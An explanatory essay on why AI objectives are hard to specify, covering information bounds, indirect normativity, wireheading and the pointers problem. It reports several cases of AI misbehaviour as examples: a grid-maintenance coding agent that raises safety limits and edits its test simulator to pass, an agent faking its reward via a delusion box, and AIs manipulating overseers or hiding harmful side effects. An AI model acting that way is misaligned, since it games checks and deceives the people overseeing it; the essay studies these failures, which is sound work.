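Marklund and colleagues apply the theorem to a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading exceeds a limit. The agent raises the limits to reduce outages, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The proxy covers this outcome but scores it far too highly.

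Someone could correct the proxy after noticing this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list and exclude in advance.

An outcome here is everything the agent will observe, including requests, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The designer would then have to provide millions or billions of terabytes. These figures are illustrations, not measurements.

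The figure of terabytes is also hard to justify from the size of the logs. The theorem is about the bits needed to identify any one safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to write one out. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough, however long the logs are. Identifying a safe outcome takes a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2^(8 trillion) is safe. Safe outcomes could conceivably be that rare if the outcomes include every possible string of data, since nearly all such strings are noise, but this would need a separate argument.

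### Are rewards independent?

The result depends largely on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about any other. For example, if the grid runs safely for a year, the log of that year and a copy with one timestamp changed have unrelated rewards. The designer's preferences then resemble verdicts decided by coin toss, which almost never have a short description, as the earlier count of possible objectives showed.

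Suppose instead that a designer wants either as many paperclips as possible or as few as possible, and the agent considers these equally likely. One bit is then enough to rank every outcome in every environment. The theorem doesn't apply here because the rewards are related. A designer whose values follow a short rule that the agent already considers likely may therefore need to send very few bits.

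The theorem also assumes that the set of attainable outcomes carries no information about what the designer wants, which seems unlikely to be exactly true. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues point out that people have shaped the world to suit themselves and have evolved to suit it, for example by having lungs that can use the oxygen in the air. If an agent can always leave things roughly as they are, at least one attainable outcome is probably quite good. How much this would lower the bound depends on how easily the agent could recognize that outcome.

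Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and prove a second theorem for an extreme kind of similarity. They divide the outcomes into cells, with the same reward for every outcome in a cell and independent rewards for different cells. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. The designer needs a contingency plan of safe cells instead of safe outcomes.

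They doubt that this helps much. If similar outcomes are equally attainable, then in a deterministic environment the outcomes in a cell might be all attainable or all unattainable. A cell would then be no more attainable than a single outcome, and the bound would remain as high.

The lower bound can also be much smaller. Suppose each cell contains 10 million outcomes, and each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Each cell then has a 99.995% chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, and the lower bound in the earlier example falls from about 4 million bits to about four. The designer could name one safe cell, which takes about ten bits, and the agent would almost always be able to reach an outcome in it.

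"The grid runs safely all year" may be a cell of this kind. An agent can rarely produce one exact log of such a year, but it may have many ways to produce some log that fits. The assumption that the outcomes in a cell are all attainable or all unattainable is therefore as important as the assumption that rewards are independent. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of similarity to future work, including patterns that connect different cells, such as "more is better".

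### A less capable agent

In the model, an agent that follows the best uninformed policy is safe, and it gets V₀ on average without receiving any bits from the designer. The danger arises when an agent is extremely good at maximizing an inaccurate proxy.

Marklund and colleagues therefore study an agent that departs only slightly from uninformed behavior. It starts with equal probabilities for all the best uninformed policies, multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λ × the policy's expected proxy reward), and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. λ sets how hard the agent optimizes. With two policies whose expected proxy rewards differ by 1, the agent gives the higher-scoring one a probability of about 52% if λ is 0.1, 73% if λ is 1, and more than 99.99% if λ is 10.

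They prove that however few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some value of λ above 0 give an expected true reward higher than V₀. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true reward. Their proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise, and shows that performance improves as λ first rises above 0.

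The improvement may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the right λ. Developers already use similar limits when they keep a language model close to its original behavior during further training or stop that training early. Both methods also limit how useful the system can become.

### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Robin Young (2025) argues more broadly in *What is Harm?* that no formal system can completely specify harm when harm is defined outside the system. Young defines a specification as a set of possible states, the labels "harmful" and "not harmful", the rules that assign them, and the information these encode. The ground truth, O, is the correct assignment of labels.

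His theorem uses entropy, the amount of uncertainty about something in bits. If all the possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of how many there are. Writing S for the information in the specification, the theorem is

I(O; S) < H(O),

where H(O) is the entropy of the ground truth. In other words, the specification always misses some of the information about harm. Young's proof sketch has two steps. Because O is external to the system, it contains information that the system lacks. But a complete specification would determine O fully, so none can exist.

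The proof's first step assumes its conclusion. A text can fully state a fact about the world outside it. Suppose a drug is harmful above some whole number of milligrams, and before anyone investigates, every limit from 1 to 1,024 is equally likely. H(O) is then 10 bits. If researchers find the limit and a designer copies it correctly into the specification, I(O; S) is also 10 bits, so the theorem fails.

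A weaker version of the theorem is true. If H(O) is more than n bits, no specification of n bits can capture all of O. This rules out short specifications when harm follows no pattern, but not when it follows a short rule.

Young also argues from the ambiguity of the word "harm". He defines the semantic entropy of a concept as the entropy of the probabilities of its possible meanings. If "harm" is equally likely to mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage, its semantic entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. He conjectures that no system can guarantee alignment when semantic entropy is above zero. To support this, he infers that the specification must miss something because H(O) is above zero, but the drug example has 10 bits of entropy and a complete specification.

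His own example is a medical triage system that must treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with a severe injury. Minimizing total harm may favor the five, while minimizing the worst harm to any individual favors the one. People may never agree on which rule is right, and that is a serious problem for anyone writing the objective. But both rules are short and cover every case, and telling the system which to follow takes one bit.

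Young proposes the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of alignment. If people's labels for a thousand triage cases had an entropy of 0.8 bits and a system's predictions provided 0.4 bits of information about them, the ratio would be ½. This would show that the system is imperfect, but not that every possible system must be. He also suggests testing whether I(O; S) is at most H(O), but the result is guaranteed because mutual information can never exceed entropy. He acknowledges that critics could challenge the proof's assumptions about formal systems and external reference, and that a division into harmful and harmless leaves out degrees of harm.

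A specification that leaves something out may still be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. Suppose the railway agent's table had no entry for a crash, but a mechanical lock prevented both trains from turning at once. The missing entry would do no harm. Without the lock, the complete table would lead to disaster because it gives a crash a value of 1.0.

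## Objectives that point to a judge instead of describing outcomes

A designer who can't describe everything harmful may still know someone who would recognize it, and the objective can point to that person as a judge. "Whatever Alice would approve of after thinking it over" is only nine words, but it applies to outcomes that neither Alice nor the designer has imagined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity. According to the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, it covers attempts to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

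### Reference by pointing

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word can refer to a thing through its users' contact with it, even if they can't say what sets it apart. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that its rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have stated the difference, but Putnam held that "water" already referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on the other planet, because each community had learned the word from its own samples.

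Kripke made a similar point about names. Suppose Gödel had stolen the incompleteness theorem from an unknown man called Schmidt. Someone who believed only that "Gödel proved the theorem" would still be talking about Gödel, and would be wrong about him. The name refers to Gödel through a chain of speakers who learned it from one another, going back to Gödel himself.

A short text can point to something that has no short description. "The coin tosses recorded in this file" is only seven words long, but it can refer to a million random bits because the file supplies them. The counting limit from the Berry paradox still applies, because each text points to at most one thing in any one world.

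Pointing can also fail. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things released, but no such substance exists. Jade, one of Putnam's examples, turned out to be two different minerals. Even a good sample doesn't settle what the word refers to, since a glass of water is a sample of H₂O, of liquids and of drinks. Some philosophers reply that "water" abbreviates a description, roughly "whatever the clear liquid around here is made of". This dispute matters little for an objective, because its author has to specify both the sample and the kind of similarity that counts.

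### Christiano's hypothetical judge

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to define "whatever this person would decide" mathematically. He didn't consider his proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when an AI pursues it without restrictions.

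The definition has three parts:

1. H is a model of one person's brain. The designer supplies recordings of the brain, and H is the simplest program that fits them.
2. T is an imaginary environment where H can think for as long as necessary, with unlimited computing power.
3. The utility function U is whatever H eventually produces in T.

Defining U doesn't require anyone to build T or run H. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition of U to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly.

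The first difficulty is making sure that H is the person. A program that stores the recordings and plays them back also fits them, and it is about as long as the recordings. Suppose the shortest accurate model of the brain takes 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. With much less data than that, the playback program would be simpler than the accurate model, so the definition would point to something other than the person. There would then be no reason to expect H's answers to new questions to match the person's.

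More data helps, because most wrong models soon make a wrong prediction. Christiano has argued that the fragility of minds helps too, because a slightly damaged simulation of a brain behaves very differently from the person, so observations quickly rule it out. However, a program that imitates the person perfectly until it meets a very unusual situation, such as T, would also fit the data. The definition excludes this program only if it is longer than an accurate model.

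The designer must also specify what H perceives at the start, how H uses the computer, where the answer appears, how to read it, and what U is if no answer ever comes. In the discussion *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, Christiano said he had in mind a process that outputs a single number, which the AI tries to influence. The people inside the process could simulate the AI and choose the number based on what the AI does. In other descriptions of the proposal, H outputs a complete utility function.

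### Which limits the judge removes

The designer no longer has to describe or foresee outcomes. The lower bound that Marklund and colleagues proved still applies under their assumptions, because the recordings are part of the designer's message. But a scanner can record much more than a person can dictate. In the earlier simple case, the designer had to provide about 4 million bits. Recordings of 10¹⁵ bits contain 250 million times as many, although most of those bits have nothing to do with values.

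An objective that points to a judge, H, lets the designer put off choosing the words needed to describe outcomes. H can invent words later, study physics and decide what "happiness" should cover if the world turns out to be very different from what people believed. H would also have to resolve any ontological crisis, where a goal's terms no longer fit the agent's model of the world.

An objective that points to a judge is still subject to the information limit. If T's computer is an ordinary one with unlimited time and memory, H and T together form a program of about 10¹⁵ bits. Everything H writes is the output of that program, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 10¹⁵ bits, however long H works. If an outcome consists of the answers to fifty yes-or-no questions, almost every way to sort the outcomes into good and bad takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits to describe, so H could produce hardly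 any of these sortings. This isn't a defect if the aim is to capture the person's own values, since an accurate model of the brain already contains whatever values are in it.

H can't escape the limits of the designer's language either. U is defined as "the output of H in T", and both that expression and the rule for reading the output belong to the designer's language. If the designer writes the definition in set theory, it can include the rule "read the output as a formula of arithmetic", but by Tarski's theorem it can't include a rule for reading outputs of every length as formulas of set theory. H may invent a stronger language, but the definition has no rule for reading an answer written in it. Changing the rule to "whatever H means" would require defining what H's words refer to in every language H might invent.

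H can extend the vocabulary by abbreviation, for instance by using one new word for a concept that takes a million pages to define, but any objective H returns can still be expressed in the original language.

### Finding out what the judge would say

An agent can often estimate a number it can't compute. The prime number theorem gives the number of primes below 2^(2^100) to within one part in 10²⁹, without anyone counting them. No comparable theorem exists for H, but Christiano hoped that an AI at least as clever as people could reason about H the way people do. If we can tell that H would object to torture, such an AI should be able to tell too, perhaps by observing people or asking them.

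A commenter in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* constructed a case where the AI can't learn this from the definition. The définition contains a cryptographic hash of the recordings instead of the recordings themselves. A hash is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from the recordings but practically impossible to reverse. U can then begin with an exhaustive search for the recordings that match. If the hash is long enough for only one set of recordings to match, U is the same as before. But an AI that can't break the hash can learn nothing about torture from the definition alone, so a definition can refer to the right judge and still give the agent no guidance.

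Another worry in the discussion was that the AI might use all the resources it could reach to compute U, and do great damage before it learned that H objects. The reply was that an AI clever enough to realize it should take over the world to serve H could probably also realize it should do so without destroying anything. That seems plausible only if the AI learns the obvious parts of H's values early.

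### Is the judge trustworthy?

Someone with unlimited power over an imaginary world may not remain a good judge. Commenters suggested that H might become resentful, find endless entertainment in simulated companions, or change values over a very long period of reflection. Christiano replied that H would probably begin by making a pleasant environment and a community of colleagues. He also acknowledged that a person who discovered an infinitely powerful computer would realize they were in a hypothetical situation, and might change their mind about the moral importance of hypothetical people.

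*Extrapolating Values Without Outsourcing* objects that Christiano formalized how to hand the problem of values to simulated people but did not explain how they would solve it. The paper favors discovering the brain's decision procedure and improving it by that procedure's own standards. The objection has little force as a complaint about reference, since people could refer to water before chemistry explained what it was. It has more force as a complaint about safety, because nobody can check an answer that the simulated people have not yet produced.

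*On the Limits of Idealized Values* raises deeper problems for any ideal judge, including circularity and indeterminacy. Choosing the judge's ideal conditions already requires values, so not all values can come from the judge. If H would reach one conclusion after starting with a library and the opposite one after starting with a group of friends, the person's present values may not determine which is right. A formal definition hides this indeterminacy because it always selects one environment and therefore one answer.

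Christiano later moved towards using real people as judges. He wanted the AI to make predictions about humans living in the real world under an AI's protection, because hypothetical people in bizarre circumstances might reach bad conclusions and would be hard to predict.

A later proposal, "question-answer counterfactual intervals" (QACI), also uses a person in the real world. Leake and Persson formalize it in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*. A person receives a question stored as data and later stores an answer. The AI's goal refers to the answers the person would have given if the data had held other questions. This requires mathematics that can find the question in a description of the whole world, replace it and locate the answer. *A Rough Sketch of Formal Aligned AI Using QACI* uses functions that extract a piece of data from other worlds "in the same way" as from the original.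 These functions are expected to return garbage in the great majority of worlds, and the hope is that the correct cases will outweigh the noise. The phrase "in the same way" leaves open what counts as the same, as does "the same stuff as this sample".

### The reward channel

The shortest pointer is the objective of AIXI and other standard reinforcement learners, which is to maximize whatever numbers they receive as rewards. It covers every outcome the agent can encounter, because each history the agent considers includes its rewards. A person may be giving those rewards for good work, but the objective refers only to the numbers, not to the person or the work. If the word "water" worked this way, it would refer to anything that looked like a clear liquid, including a good enough hologram of a lake.

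*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) discusses a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in which this difference matters. Their agent has a delusion box, which changes the agent's observations in any way the agent chooses. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the agent can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.

Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it could earn honestly if the box exists. Trying the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), even if honest work would earn a perfect 1 in a world without the box. So trying the box is better whenever P is above 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.8, the agent only has to be more than about 83% sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments fall short of complete proofs. He describes the box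 as a formal version of wireheading, a term that comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centers.

### Pointing past the signal

Hibbard's remedy is to base utility on the agent's model of its environment, in two steps. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, with a preference for simpler models. Utility then depends on z, the sequence of hidden states that the model infers behind those observations:

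u(h) = the sum of P(z | h, q) × u(h, z) over all possible z.

Suppose an agent gets 1 if a greenhouse is above freezing and 0 if it isn't, so its utility is the probability that the greenhouse is above freezing. Without a thermometer this might be 60%, and after a warm reading from a reliable one it might be 95%. If the agent sets the delusion box to show a warm reading, its model predicts that reading whatever the temperature is. The reading is no longer evidence, so the probability stays at 60%. Repairing the heater raises it to 90%, so the agent prefers the repair. This works because the model accounts for the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the agent knows that it switched on the box. Hibbard compares using the box to watching a film, which changes what people see but not what they believe about the real world.

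*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly distinguishes the world's inner state from the agent's self-delusion. A utility function that depends only on the inner state gives the agent no incentive to delude itself, but one that depends on the received reward is highest when a delusion fixes the reward at 1. Hibbard told the paper's authors that his own utility functions differed in spirit from those based on the inner state.

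The same paper warns that an agent still learning which utility function is correct may take a less direct route, influencing the evidence to favor one that is easier to satisfy. An agent that learns what Alice wants by asking her might similarly persuade her to want less. Christiano's 2012 judge is harder to influence, because H's output is a mathematical fact that persuasion in the real world can't change. One commenter objected that the AI's choices would still affect H if H simulated the AI while deciding what to output. Another replied that the process should take no input from the AI and should treat running the AI as dangerous.

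Model-based utility also makes some description necessary again, because the agent learns its model after the designer has written the objective, and the designer doesn't know what the model will contain. Hibbard's solution is to include specifications that the agent matches to structures in its model. A person's specification might contain a name, an address, a physical description and photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or continues searching. Hibbard expects the method to work for agents in the physical world, which designers know something about, but not in an arbitrary environment. He supports it with two examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

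*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the utility of any moment depends on the agent's entire history, because the model depends on that history. If the agent discovers tomorrow that the thermometer was broken, the value it gives to today changes too. The objective's text and the kind of thing it refers to stay the same.

### The pointers problem

Matching works only if the agent's model contains what people care about. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the difficulty of connecting the two "the pointers problem". *The Pointers Problem* begins with an AI that asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. One world has a genocide in a distant country. The person would strongly prefer an otherwise similar world without it, but ranks the two similarly because the pictures don't show the genocide. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* concludes that an AI relying only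 on such feedback would optimize people's estimates of their values, and would therefore treat suffering nobody can see as acceptable.

Observing for longer doesn't always help. In another of Wentworth's examples, people pay to have their names engraved on a spacecraft that then leaves the solar system. They care whether the names are really there, but they may never find out. They value a latent variable, which is something in their model of the world that they infer or assume but don't observe directly.

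A latent variable in a person's model may have no counterpart in the AI's model, or it may have several. Someone may want their grandmother's ghost to be at peace, which raises the same problem as the souls in Tegmark's example. Here the goal has to be translated from a person's model to an AI's, whereas de Blanc's method translates between two models of one agent. Christiano's judge doesn't avoid this translation. If H returns a utility function that rewards happy people, the AI must still find people and happiness in its own model of the world, unless H supplies a way to find them in any model.

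Wentworth thinks there is probably a general method for matching the variables of two models, and that it would report an error in cases like the ghost. Abram Demski thinks designers shouldn't impose such a method, because people have preferences about how to deal with a mismatch. He suggests that the AI should use people's beliefs as well as their values, since even a perfect utility function can lead to plans people don't trust when combined with beliefs they reject. One reader was horrified at the idea of an AI adopting human beliefs. Demski answered that he meant the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, so his proposal again points to an idealized judge.

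Another critic argued that an advanced AI will understand English well enough to know what people's words refer to, so people can find the variables by asking it. Wentworth replied that understanding isn't enough, because the AI's objective must also point to what the words mean. Suppose an AI's training rewards it for getting someone to press a button, and that person promises to press it if the AI designs a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.
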